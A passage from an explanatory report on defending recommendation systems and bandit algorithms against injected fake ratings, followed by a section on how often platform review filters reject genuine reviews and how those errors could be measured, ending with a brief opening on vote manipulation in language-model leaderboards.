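so an account with a 10% chance of being genuine counts for a tenth as much as one that is certainly genuine. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, found a weakness in this design. GraphRfi learns from labelled accounts, and some fakes carry the label "genuine" because nobody has caught them. As training continues, the network learns to reproduce the labels, so these fakes end up with almost full weight.

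Lai and colleagues' own system, PDR, treats the labels as uncertain. An account labelled genuine starts with a 20% probability of being fake, and one labelled fake starts with 99%. A network then estimates this probability from the ratings. If the estimate is confident, PDR moves the starting value slightly towards it. For example, if an account starts at 20% and the network estimates 90%, the probability rises to 23.5%. It can also fall when the network classifies an account as genuine.

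The tests used Yelp reviews of 201 Chicago restaurants and hotels, and Amazon reviews of films. The attacker injected fake accounts with 15 ratings each to promote five randomly chosen items, and the defender knew 30% of the fake accounts. The table shows how often a promoted item appeared in a user's top ten when the recommender used matrix factorisation. "Fixed labels" means a similar weighting system that treats the labels as certain.

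| Data | Fakes, as a share of users | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | none | 21.4% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Yelp | 1% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| Yelp | 2% | 88.0% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| Amazon | none | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Amazon | 1% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| Amazon | 2% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

On Yelp, weighting prevented most of the rise in the share of top tens containing promoted items, and treating the labels as uncertain lowered that share by only another three or four percentage points. On Amazon, neither fixed labels nor PDR, which treats labels as uncertain, gave much protection when fakes equalled 1% of users. These results are for Lai and colleagues' own attack, the strongest they tested. Against an older attack with 2% fakes on Amazon, promoted items appeared in 22.0% of top tens with PDR, 38.2% with fixed labels and 40.7% with no defence.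 When the same attack used only 0.3% fakes, fixed labels made the result worse, raising the share from 20.1% with no defence to 27.4%.

Lai and colleagues also compared PDR with deleting the fakes the defender knew about, this time with GraphRfi as the recommender. PDR gave the best protection, while deletion was sometimes no better than leaving the known fakes in. Deletion removed 30% of the fakes. GraphRfi needs labelled fakes to learn what fakes look like, and deletion took away the examples that most resembled the remaining 70%.

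This argument against deletion is weaker than it first appears. The comparison did not test excluding known fakes from the data that train a platform's recommendations while still using them to train its detector. The deletion test also removed only accounts that really were fake, so it does not measure the harm to genuine users when a detector makes mistakes.

### Weighting records in a bandit

In UCB, a record affects both an arm's average and its count, N, so a platform that reduces a record's weight has to reduce it in both. In the running example, an attacker has added 1,526 zeros to the newcomer's 346 genuine records, which average 0.7. If a detector gives each zero a weight of 0.2, the newcomer's average rises from 0.13 to 0.37 and its N falls to about 651. At round 20,000, the newcomer's index is 0.56, just above the target's 0.55, so UCB shows the newcomer again.

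If the platform corrects only the average, N remains 1,872 and the bonus stays small. The index is then 0.48, so the newcomer remains hidden. The platform would have to give each zero a weight below 0.14 to bring the newcomer back.

The weights in RCLUB-WCU would not achieve this, because they don't depend on how suspicious a record looks.

### Bandits that tolerate false feedback

A learner can also resist manipulation without trying to identify it. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that common nearest-neighbour algorithms can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other classes, which they call linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust. Research on bandits has calculated how much regret a given amount of false feedback must cause. This kind of attack is called reward poisoning, and the amount of false feedback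 is the corruption budget, C.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2018), Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme widen each arm's confidence interval to allow for the attack. The interval is

average ± ( √(log(2/δ) / N) + C / N )

The first term allows for chance and the second for false rewards, since changes that add up to C can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N. The algorithm shows all remaining arms equally often and eliminates an arm once its interval lies wholly below the leader's.

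This method rejects no genuine feedback, but it learns more slowly. With two restaurants at 0.7 and 0.5 and log(2/δ) = 13.8, the algorithm would normally eliminate the worse one after about 1,400 showings of each. If the platform allows for a C of 1,000, elimination takes about 14,500 showings of each, even if nobody attacks. Showing the worse restaurant then adds about 2,900 to the regret instead of 280. An attacker who kept it at the top for a million rounds would add 200,000.

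Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the attack adds regret of order at most KC, where K is the number of arms and C is the attacker's total budget for changing rewards. Eliminating an arm takes roughly C / gap more showings, where the gap is the difference between its mean reward and the best arm's. Each showing adds regret equal to the gap, so each arm adds about C.

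The platform rarely knows C, the total amount of false reward, so the 2018 paper runs several copies of an elimination algorithm and assigns each round to one of them at random. Each copy receives about half as many rounds as the one before. If C is 1,000, a copy that handles one round in 1,000 receives only about one unit of false reward, because the attacker can't tell in advance which rounds it will handle. When this slow but reliable copy eliminates an arm, the faster copies eliminate it too.

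The resulting regret is of order CK² · log T / gap. With ten arms, a million rounds, a gap of 0.2 and a C of 1,000, that is about 6.9 million, more than the number of rounds. Gupta, Koren and Talwar's BARBAR, on which Secure-BARBAR builds, reduces this to order K · log²T / gap + KC, or about 20,000. BARBAR never eliminates an arm permanently, so an arm can recover after false rewards have lowered its estimated reward.

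### When the attacker sees the chosen arm

Random choices protect the learner only if the attacker must decide how to alter the rewards before seeing which arm the algorithm draws. Wang and colleagues study an attacker who sees both the arm and its reward before altering the reward. The table compares the two cases, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| | Attacker decides before the draw | Attacker sees the arm first |
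|---|---|---|
| Extra regret if the platform knows C | C | KC |
| Regret if the platform does not know C | K / gap + KC | √(KT) + KC², or KC√T, or √(KC) · T^(2/3) |

The factor K appears because the attacker uses up its corruption budget only when the learner draws the arm under attack. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. An attacker who replaces the good arm's first C rewards with 0 makes all K arms look the same. The learner then has to try arm after arm about C times each, which causes regret of order KC. An attacker who had to decide before the draw would also waste corruption on rounds in which the learner drew another arm. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order KC when the attacker sees the arm before deciding. They adapt a result from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and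 colleagues, 2020), which studies bandits in which an arm's reward is a linear function of its features.

Regret can be much higher when the platform doesn't know C. With ten arms, a million rounds and a C of 100, KC is 1,000, but √(KT) + KC² is about 103,000. Bogunovic and colleagues found the same pattern in linear bandits, where the extra regret is proportional to C if the platform knows it and to C² if it doesn't. They also show that when the contexts, such as the customers, are diverse enough, a simple greedy algorithm is robust without deliberate exploration.

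The square arises because a learner that does better on honest data can be misled with smaller total changes to its rewards. Suppose the attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the target until the target looks best. The learner can't distinguish these rewards from honest ones in a case where the target really is best. A good learner would rarely draw the other arms in that case, and the attacker changes a reward only when it does. The total change needed is therefore about as large as the learner's normal regret.

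If a learner's normal regret over T rounds is of order √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds, an attack budget C of the same order is enough to make the learner fail in most rounds. For an algorithm whose normal regret grows as T^α, with α between ½ and 1, the extra regret from the attack must grow at least as fast as C^(1/α), which is C² when α is ½. No algorithm can therefore keep the usual logarithmic regret and also limit the extra regret from an unknown attack of this kind to a fixed power of C.

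*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the attack to algorithms designed for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. It proves that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, an attacker can make it choose the target in nearly every round while keeping the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than T.

### What the simulations found

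Wang and colleagues compared their algorithms with the older ones on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, with C set to 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000, and the attacker used the method of Jun and colleagues. When the algorithms were given C, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds for those with widened intervals, and the older ones performed poorly. When C was unknown, the 2018 algorithm did well without an attack, did poorly at 6,000 and failed at 9,000. At that level, only the algorithms that choose among several guesses for C still had regret that grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

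These results go beyond what the theorems guarantee. When C is 3,000, all three bounds for an unknown C already exceed the 200,000 rounds if the constants are about 1. The simulations used only one attack, which Jun and colleagues designed for UCB and ε-greedy, so an attack designed for the new algorithms might do more damage.

Regret can also fail to reflect harm to the businesses a platform recommends. If two restaurants both average 0.7, showing only one of them adds no regret, but the other loses all the customers the app would have sent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, prove that an attacker whose corruption budget hardly grows with the number of rounds can cause unfair choices in a fixed share of rounds while regret stays at its usual order.

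Their algorithms give one arm more exposure than another only when the data establish that it is better for that particular customer. With linear rewards, this fairness requirement raises regret from order log T to order log²T, and an attack adds a term of order C. In simulations, including one based on real wine data, the robust versions substantially reduced the damage to fairness and reward. But a platform has to set the thresholds in these versions according to how much manipulation it expects.

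### Do the guarantees cover injected records?

None of these bandit theorems covers injection. An injected record adds to an arm's count, can be for an arm the algorithm hasn't chosen, and doesn't need a round of its own. A poisoner can change a reward between 0 and 1 by at most 1 in each round, so C can't exceed T, but an injector can submit thousands of records between two rounds.

The widened interval may still work. If the distances between an arm's fake rewards and its true mean add up to at most C, the fakes can't shift an average of N records by more than C/N. In the running example, the 1,526 zeros are each 0.7 below the newcomer's true mean, so C is about 1,070. With 1,872 records on the newcomer, C/N is 0.57, so the interval around its average of 0.13 reaches 0.70, and the algorithm would not eliminate the newcomer. This is a calculation, not a published guarantee, and the platform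 would have to know C.

The algorithm must also choose which arm to show next by counting how many times it has shown each arm, not how many records each arm has. Otherwise, the 1,526 fake records would make the newcomer appear well tested, and the algorithm would show the other arms instead.

BARBAR, like Secure-BARBAR, loses more of its protection, because an injector can place every fake on the arm it is meant for.

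The lower bound of order KC does not carry over directly either, because its attacker erases genuine rewards. Zeng and colleagues provide a corresponding warning for injection. They consider algorithms that draw an arm only a limited number of times once its average has fallen below another's. UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy all belong to this class. The number of fakes that is enough to suppress an arm is proportional to

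genuine records so far + later draws of the arm

If that sum grows more slowly than T, so does the cost of the attack.

### Accepting a permanent loss

The same formula suggests that a bandit can defend itself by continuing to draw arms that look bad, because the attacker must then submit more fakes. Random choices already have a similar effect against reward poisoning. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that the total change to rewards needed to steer UCB grows roughly as √log T, while steering ε-greedy requires a total change of at least order log T. For T = 1 million rounds, these are 3.7 and 13.8 before constants.

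*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024) presents two simple defences inspired partly by behavioural economics, which often models people as likely, but not certain, to choose better options. As Zeng and colleagues note, the protection resembles the way unsolicited genuine ratings dilute fakes. Zuo measures success by the competitive ratio, the learner's total reward divided by what the best arm would have earned, and proves that it can come arbitrarily close to 1.

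A ratio of 0.99 still means losing 1% of the reward, however long the system runs. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.7, the loss is 7,000 over a million rounds and 14,000 over two million. Zeng and colleagues point out that the regret of Zuo's defence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even without an attack. This loss is much larger than UCB's on honest data, but much smaller than losing 200,000 to an attack.

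Such protection can be slow to take effect. Suppose a bandit with ten restaurants picks one at random in 5% of rounds and uses UCB in the rest. If the best restaurant's ratings average 0.7 and the others' average 0.5, the random picks lower the sum of all ratings by about 9,000 over a million rounds. The newcomer is picked at random once every 200 rounds on average. After the attack with 1,526 ratings of zero, it would need nearly 400,000 rounds to collect enough genuine ratings for UCB to choose it again.

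By Zeng and colleagues' formula, an attacker who knew about the random picks could keep the newcomer down for the full million rounds with about 7,400 fakes. Over ten million rounds, the attacker would need about 70,000, so the attacker's burden, like the platform's, now grows with the number of rounds.

### When weighting silences newcomers

When a detector flags a whole group of accounts as suspicious, giving their ratings less weight is fairer to genuine users than deleting the ratings. Suppose all 346 of the newcomer's genuine raters have new accounts. Deleting their ratings would leave the restaurant with no genuine ratings. If each rating instead has a weight of 0.2, the average remains 0.7 and the effective count falls to 69. UCB's bonus at round 20,000 then rises from 0.25 to 0.57, so the algorithm shows the restaurant more often and collects more ratings.

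The average stays the same only because every rating has the same weight. Suppose 80% of a restaurant's customers are visitors with new accounts, who give it 0.8 on average, and the rest are regular users of the app, who give it 0.5. The true average is 0.74. If the visitors' ratings have a tenth of the normal weight, the average drops to 0.59, and more ratings from the same mix of people will not correct it.

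The influence limiter is fairer than most detectors to people with unusual tastes. It rewards a rater for helping a particular recipient, even if most other users disagree with them both. Fans of obscure documentaries could gain influence over one another's recommendations. But a rater has to build a reputation separately for each recipient or group of recipients, and few people rate enough items to do that. The Chicago data used by Lai and colleagues contain 67,395 ratings from 38,063 reviewers, an average of about 1.8 each.

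With the settings in the earlier example, a person's first rating moves a prediction by about 0.0001 and their second by about 0.0002, so for most of these reviewers the limiter would have almost the same effect as deletion. A person needs 14 correct ratings to gain full influence. That would fall to seven if a rule such as requiring a confirmed purchase let the platform prepare for ten fake accounts instead of 1,000, but at least three quarters of the Chicago reviewers wrote fewer than seven reviews.

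## How often do deployed filters reject genuine users?

Most published error rates for detectors of fake feedback come from tests in which researchers planted the fakes or decided in advance which users to treat as dishonest. A platform running a filter knows which reviews it removed, but rarely knows which of them were fake or how many fakes it missed. Platforms therefore mostly publish counts of removals, which alone do not give a false rejection rate.

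### Where labels come from

Measuring a filter's errors requires labeling reviews as fake or genuine, and every labeling method is biased. In a simulated attack, researchers create the fakes by their own rules and assume the original users are genuine.

Paying people to write fake reviews produces more natural text. For a dataset published in 2011, Ott and colleagues paid 400 online workers $1 each to write a review praising one of 20 Chicago hotels. A classifier using only the words distinguished these reviews from 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews with about 90% accuracy. However, the workers had no stake in the hotels and no filter to get past. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues trained classifiers on the paid reviews and tested them on reviews that Yelp's filter had rejected or kept. Accuracy fell to 53–55%, compared with 50%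 for guessing.

Asking people to judge the reviews is no better. Mukherjee and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at recognising fakes. Judges may also distrust the same things a filter does, such as short, enthusiastic reviews from new accounts, so their agreement with the filter would be weak evidence that it is right.

A platform's own filter labels millions of reviews posted on its site, some of them by actual fraudsters. But it mislabels every genuine review it rejects and every fake it misses.

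Researchers can sometimes observe fraud directly. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data from large private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers bought reviews. A seller who recruits reviewers there is almost certainly buying reviews. Sellers who never appear in the groups are harder to label, because they may be honest or may buy reviews elsewhere.

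Platforms can also ask their users about paid reviews. According to PPC Land's *Google Maps is now asking users if businesses paid for their reviews* (2026), visitors to a business can answer "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". A search consultant quoted there says that a "Yes" leads to deletions. Customers who saw an offer of a free dessert for five stars can supply evidence that no statistical filter has. A rival could also answer "Yes", so Google would need to check these reports before using them as labels.

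### Training on Yelp's filter

Mukherjee and colleagues studied about 64,000 Yelp reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered 14% of the reviews. To find out what the filter might be using, the researchers trained classifiers to predict its decisions, using equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews.

The words and word pairs in a review predicted the decision with 64% accuracy for hotels and 68% for restaurants. Five measures of the reviewer's behaviour predicted it with about 83% accuracy for both. These were the most reviews written in a day, the share of positive ratings, the average review length, the deviation from other people's ratings, and the similarity between the reviewer's own texts. Combining behaviour with word pairs raised accuracy to 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants.

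"Accuracy" here means agreement with Yelp's decisions to filter or keep reviews. Even by that standard, the best restaurant classifier flagged roughly 17% of the reviews Yelp had kept. In the natural mix of reviews, where Yelp filters 14%, slightly more than half of the reviews the classifier flagged would be ones Yelp had kept.

A detector trained on a filter's decisions learns to repeat the filter's mistakes. Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake, and its filter removes 60 fakes and 80 genuine reviews. If the filter's decisions are used as the correct labels, a perfect copy of the filter would score 100%, even though it rejects 9% of genuine reviews and misses 40% of fakes. A detector that flagged every fake and nothing else would appear to catch only 43% of fakes and wrongly reject 5% of genuine reviews.

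Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that Yelp's filter is reasonably reliable, partly because genuine reviewers would be unlikely to show the suspicious behaviour they measured. But if the filter uses that behaviour to select reviews, the filtered reviewers will show it whether or not they were dishonest. Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that filtered reviews are hard to recognise from their text because real fraudsters write convincingly. The filtered reviews would also be hard to recognise if some of them were genuine.

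Some of the behavioural figures are hard to reconcile. About 85% of the reviewers labelled as spammers gave four or five stars in more than 80% of their reviews, yet about 80% deviated from other people's ratings by at least 2.5 stars on average. A five-star rating can deviate that much only if the business's other ratings average 2.5 or less, which would be unusual for so many hotels and restaurants.

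The study does avoid another kind of circularity. When Yelp filters a review, fewer people see it, so its author gets fewer "useful" votes and friend requests. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore left those measures out. Viswanath and colleagues used both in their audit of Yelp businesses, so the filtering itself may have caused some of that audit's agreement with the filter.

Other work suggests which genuine users Yelp's filter is likely to reject. Kamerer's *Understanding the Yelp review filter* compared visible and filtered reviews of restaurants and religious organisations. It found that features of the reviewer, not the review, explained the filtering, and that the filter was much more likely to reject reviews from occasional, isolated users than from prolific ones. McGee's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* reports on research that found a similar pattern, and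 adds that Yelp admits some filtered reviews are genuine.

Kamerer's result seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that three quarters of the labelled spammers had written at least six reviews in one day. Both could be true if many filtered users wrote several reviews in one sitting and then stopped. A fraudster would do this, but so would a tourist who signs up after a holiday to review every restaurant from the trip.

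### Amazon sellers observed buying reviews

The best direct evidence about errors on a commercial platform comes from a second study of the Facebook groups, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could identify products whose sellers had bought reviews.

In 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 Facebook groups soliciting product reviews on a typical day, each averaging 16,000 members and 568 review requests per day. Research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 products from the groups in weekly rounds from October 2019 to June 2020. The comparison group was 2,714 competing products that often appeared in the same search results as a sampled product around the time it was first posted on Facebook.

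They then built a network in which two products are linked if they have a reviewer in common. Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of Amazon customers, but sellers in the groups all recruit from the same much smaller pool, so their products form dense clusters. Two measures of a product's position in the network turned out to be the most useful:

- The clustering coefficient is the share of a product's pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. A product with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if five of them are linked, the coefficient is 0.83.
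- Eigenvector centrality is high when a product shares reviewers with other products that are themselves well connected.

He et al. trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of review buyers it caught and the share of comparison products it wrongly flagged.

| Information used | Buyers caught | Comparison products flagged | AUC |
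|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 79.7% | 16.1% | 0.890 |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 74.8% | 14.2% | 0.874 |
| Review text | 55.9% | 7.1% | 0.857 |
| Images | 34.3% | 20.8% | 0.592 |
| Everything together | 83.2% | 11.9% | 0.932 |

The network had the highest AUC of any single source and detected the largest share of buyers. The paper says this high detection rate is especially important to platforms that want to avoid false positives, but the false positive rate is a separate measure, and text had the lowest. A platform could also adjust either model's threshold to reduce false positives at the expense of missing more buyers, or the reverse.

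The 11.9% may overstate the false rejection rate, because some of the comparison products may have bought reviews that the researchers did not observe. The comparison products were also close competitors of known review buyers, which could make them harder to distinguish from those buyers than random products would be.

A further test supports this. He and colleagues ran the classifier on Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, which had about 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. They had sorted the products into 20 clusters without using labels. Two clusters held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the classifier flagged, so it can't have flagged more than about 4.9% of the category. A classifier that wrongly flagged 11.9% of clean products would have exceeded that even if nobody had bought reviews. Its false rejection rate must therefore have been lower in this category, though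 its detection rate may have been lower too. He and colleagues present the clusters as evidence that a platform could find review buyers without labels, but their own classifier identified the buyers in the clusters, using the same network features as the clustering.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common buyers are. The reported figures imply that buyers made up about 43% of the test products, so about 84% of flags were correct. If buyers made up 5% of products and the error rates stayed the same, about 27% of flags would be correct.

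The study classifies products, not reviews or reviewers, so it supports auditing items. A flagged product may still have many honest reviews, and deleting all of them would punish customers for what the seller did. He et al. warn that banning flagged sellers would be harmful when the detector makes mistakes, and could lead sellers to buy fake reviews for competitors' products to get those competitors banned. They prefer lowering a suspected product's position in search results. This would reduce the reward for buying reviews, but a wrongly flagged seller would still lose sales, and a rival could still try to frame an honest seller.

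All the observed purchases were of positive reviews. To suppress a competitor on Amazon with verified negative reviews, a seller must buy the competitor's products at full price, and the competitor's other rivals share the benefit. The cost is lower where anyone can post a rating for free, as in the injection model. An attacker who used each free account only once would also leave no shared reviewers to find in the network.

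### What platforms report

Platforms publish figures covering many more reviews, but without labels showing which are genuine. Yelp reported that users contributed about 22 million reviews in 2025. Its automated software recommended about 70% of them and declined to recommend 17%. Staff removed 11%, including reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed the reviewers' accounts, and reviewers withdrew 2%. For 2024, Yelp reported that 78% were recommended, 18% were not recommended, 3% were removed by staff and 2% were withdrawn by reviewers.

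Samantaray (2026) reports in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that Google published more than one billion Maps reviews in 2025 and blocked or removed more than 292 million. If the published total excludes the removed reviews, Google rejected about 23% of all reviews. Trustpilot says its detection models removed 7.8 million fake reviews in its 2025 financial year.

Tripadvisor (2025) reports that in 2024 its automated checks passed 87.8% of reviews, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators. Moderators examined 13.5% of all reviews, some before and some after publication. NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that the company received 31.1 million submissions and classified 2.7 million of them as fake.

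| Platform | Reviews | Rejected, removed or not recommended | Automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, 2025 | more than 1 billion published | more than 292 million | combined with staff decisions |
| Yelp, 2025 | about 22 million submitted | 28%, excluding withdrawals | 17% not recommended |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million submitted | 2.7 million classified as fake | 7.3% rejected |
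| Trustpilot, 2025 | total not given with this figure | 7.8 million | 7.8 million removed by detection models |

These figures measure different things. Yelp's software also considers quality, and in 2025 Yelp made it better at identifying reviews with too little detail about the customer's experience. An honest customer who writes "Great noodles, friendly staff" could fail that test. The filter may therefore sometimes be working as intended when it rejects a genuine user, so the 17% doesn't measure how many reviews are fake or how many are rejected by mistake.

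Reviews classed as "fake" can include ones by real customers. Tripadvisor linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses reward staff for positive reviews. A waiter who earns a bonus for each five-star review may well ask real diners to write them. Tripadvisor has good reason to exclude these reviews, since the schemes select happy customers, but some diners may have described their meals honestly.

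### Why a count of removals is not a detection rate

If f is the share of reviews that are fake, d the detection rate and r the false rejection rate, then

share removed = f·d + (1 − f)·r

A platform publishes only the share of reviews it removes, and very different filters can remove the same share. Suppose two platforms each remove 8% of reviews. On the first, 10% of reviews are fake, and the filter catches 75% of them and rejects 0.6% of genuine reviews. On the second, 4% are fake, and the filter catches 50% of them and rejects 6.25% of genuine reviews. About 94% of the reviews removed from the first platform are fake, compared with 25% on the second.

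Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Tripadvisor's count of fake reviews more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but the company attributed this partly to stricter policies and better detection, according to NBC DFW. The count could therefore have risen without any increase in fraud.

The share of Yelp reviews removed by staff rose from 3% to 11% in a year. Yelp also closed 1.3 million accounts, more than twice as many as the year before, and said the main cause was scams involving fake airline support lines. Yelp removes an account's reviews when it closes the account for deceptive or abusive behaviour, so these closures may explain much of the increase in removed reviews. It closed fewer than 2,000 accounts in the US and Canada for belonging to review exchange rings or similar activity.

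Counts of removed reviews can also miss genuine users who never get to post. Google now pauses new reviews on a business's profile during a sudden wave of spam, much as Yelp does when a business is in the news. A real customer who tries to post during a pause and doesn't return will not appear among the 292 million removals or in any appeal statistics.

### What appeals can and can't measure

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove or restrict their content. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' internal systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, when large platforms that disclosed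 outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These numbers show that content moderation makes many mistakes, but they do not give a reversal rate for reviews. They cover all kinds of posts and accounts, and TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the totals. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six social media platforms and no review sites. The Act does apply to reviews, however, and ODS Service's *Amazon Services Europe* describes how users can dispute Amazon's decisions to remove or keep them.

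Even a reversal rate for reviews would not be a false rejection rate. Suppose a platform receives a million reviews, 100,000 of them fake. It removes 80,000 fakes and 20,000 genuine reviews. Only 5% of the authors of the removed genuine reviews appeal, and the platform restores 600 of those 1,000 reviews. Authors of fakes file another 400 appeals, and the platform mistakenly restores 20 of their reviews.

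In this example, 20% of the platform's removals were mistakes, and its false rejection rate is 2.2% because it rejected 20,000 of 900,000 genuine reviews. The platform can instead report that it reversed 44% of the decisions users appealed, or only 0.6% of all removals. The rate among appeals overstates the share of removals that were mistakes because honest users appealed more often than fraudsters. It would understate that share if fraudsters, who have money at stake, appealed more often. Reversals as a share of all removals also understate it whenever many wronged users don't appeal.

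Few genuine reviewers are likely to appeal when a filter removes their review. Someone whose only contribution is a short review of a café gains nothing from having it restored, and may not know it was removed. The platform may also judge an appeal using the same evidence that caused the filter's mistake.

The Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Google publishes these reports twice a year, and its *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Maps and several other services. How a platform found the errors matters, because a rate calculated from successful appeals has the same weakness as the example, which a random sample of decisions avoids.

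Published counts may also exclude corrected mistakes. On Maps in Germany, Google shows how many of a business's reviews it removed over the past year because of defamation complaints. According to Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany*, the notice gives a range, such as 11 to 20, and leaves out reviews that Google restored after an appeal. Readers can use the range to estimate how many reviews are still missing, but not how often the original decision was wrong.

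### When platforms remove reviews in bulk

In 2026, app developers on Shopify's App Store complained that the company had removed genuine reviews in a campaign against fake ones. In a thread on Shopify's developer forum, *Strengthening trust in App Store reviews*, one developer wrote that the oldest review he had lost was probably from a customer who had used his app for two and a half years and made 30 subscription payments. He said other removed reviews came from people who had subscribed for at least a year and a half. He expected Shopify to reinstate them, and was more concerned that some dubious apps seemed to have lost fewer reviews than he had.

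Another post, *Real customer reviews removed in error (AI Speed & Auction+)*, says that one app's review count fell from 37 to 17, with no notice of which reviews were removed or why. *Destroying trust in App Store reviews* describes how this lack of notice made appeals difficult, because Shopify asked developers to list the removed reviews but had not told them which ones they were. The post's author pieced together his list from old notification emails and a public web archive.

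These claims come from people who lost reviews, and nobody independent has checked them. Long subscriptions are good evidence that the customers were real, but not that they wrote their reviews without an incentive. The posts can't establish an error rate, because developers who lost only fake reviews had little reason to complain in public. The posts do show how someone can have grounds for an appeal but lack the information needed to make one.

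Small businesses lose the most when a filter removes a genuine review. If a restaurant has five reviews averaging 4.0 stars and loses a five-star one, its average drops to 3.75. The same loss at a restaurant with 500 reviews and the same average lowers it by 0.002. A new business also tends to have no other evidence of its quality, so losing half its reviews can make it look untested.

If Kamerer's findings still hold for current filters, most of the genuine reviews that filters reject probably come from newcomers and occasional users. Kamerer and colleagues agree that platforms are probably right to be wary of new users in general, but their results suggest that experienced reviewers also post many of the fakes. A filter that relies heavily on an account's history could accept those reviewers while rejecting honest first-time reviewers.

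### How to measure the errors

A platform could measure its filter's errors by having independent checkers examine random samples of both removed and kept reviews. The checkers should not know what the filter decided. They need evidence that the filter did not use, such as receipts, bookings or an interview with the reviewer, because people are poor at recognising fakes from the text alone.

Let R be the number of removed reviews and g the share of them that the checkers find to be genuine. Let K be the number of kept reviews and q the share of them found to be fake. Then

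false rejection rate = R·g / (R·g + K·(1 − q))

detection rate = R·(1 − g) / (R·(1 − g) + K·q)

Suppose a platform removed 80,000 of a million reviews. Checkers find 250 genuine reviews in a sample of 1,000 removed ones, and 20 fakes in a sample of 1,000 kept ones. The platform has rejected about 20,000 genuine reviews and kept about 18,400 fakes. Its false rejection rate is 2.2% and its detection rate is 77%.

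The false rejection rate is the easier of the two to measure. Allowing for sampling error, it is between about 1.9% and 2.4%, and it hardly depends on how many of the kept reviews are fake. It would be 2.1% if none of them were fake and 2.4% if 10% were. A platform could therefore publish a useful estimate of how many genuine reviews it rejects after checking a thousand removed reviews.

The detection rate is much less certain, ranging from about 68% to 84%, because it depends on only 20 fakes found in the kept sample. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the checkers. If they wrongly called 2% of genuine reviews fake, they would find about 20 "fakes" in a kept sample that contained none.

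Checkers won't be able to classify every removed review, so the platform should report the false rejection rate as a range. For example, if they found 200 removed reviews genuine and 500 fake but could not classify the other 300, the rate would be between 1.7% (if all 300 were fake) and 4.2% (if all 300 were genuine). Leaving out the undecided reviews would be misleading, because new customers with little history are probably the hardest to verify. The platform should also draw separate samples for new accounts and for businesses with few reviews.

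Outsiders rarely have the data for such a test. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that platforms' private data is usually unavailable to external parties or regulators who want to audit claims about fake reviews. Independent investigations can still find fakes that platforms missed. The British consumer group Which? reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that, after its investigation, Trustpilot removed suspected fake reviews from the businesses involved, some of which it had not known about.

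An outside group could measure false rejections by recruiting 500 diners who had kept their receipts and had already posted a review, then checking whether each review was still visible. If 25 had disappeared, the false rejection rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The group would have to recruit diners without regard to whether they had lost a review, since a public appeal for victims would attract mainly those who had. It should also not pay anyone to write a review, because the platform would then be right to remove it.

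## Do these detectors protect public votes that rank language models?

People who vote on a leaderboard of language models have bought nothing, so a receipt can't help verify their votes as it can a restaurant review. The best-known such leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that rankings affect developers' publicity, funding and revenue, so developers have a motive to cheat.

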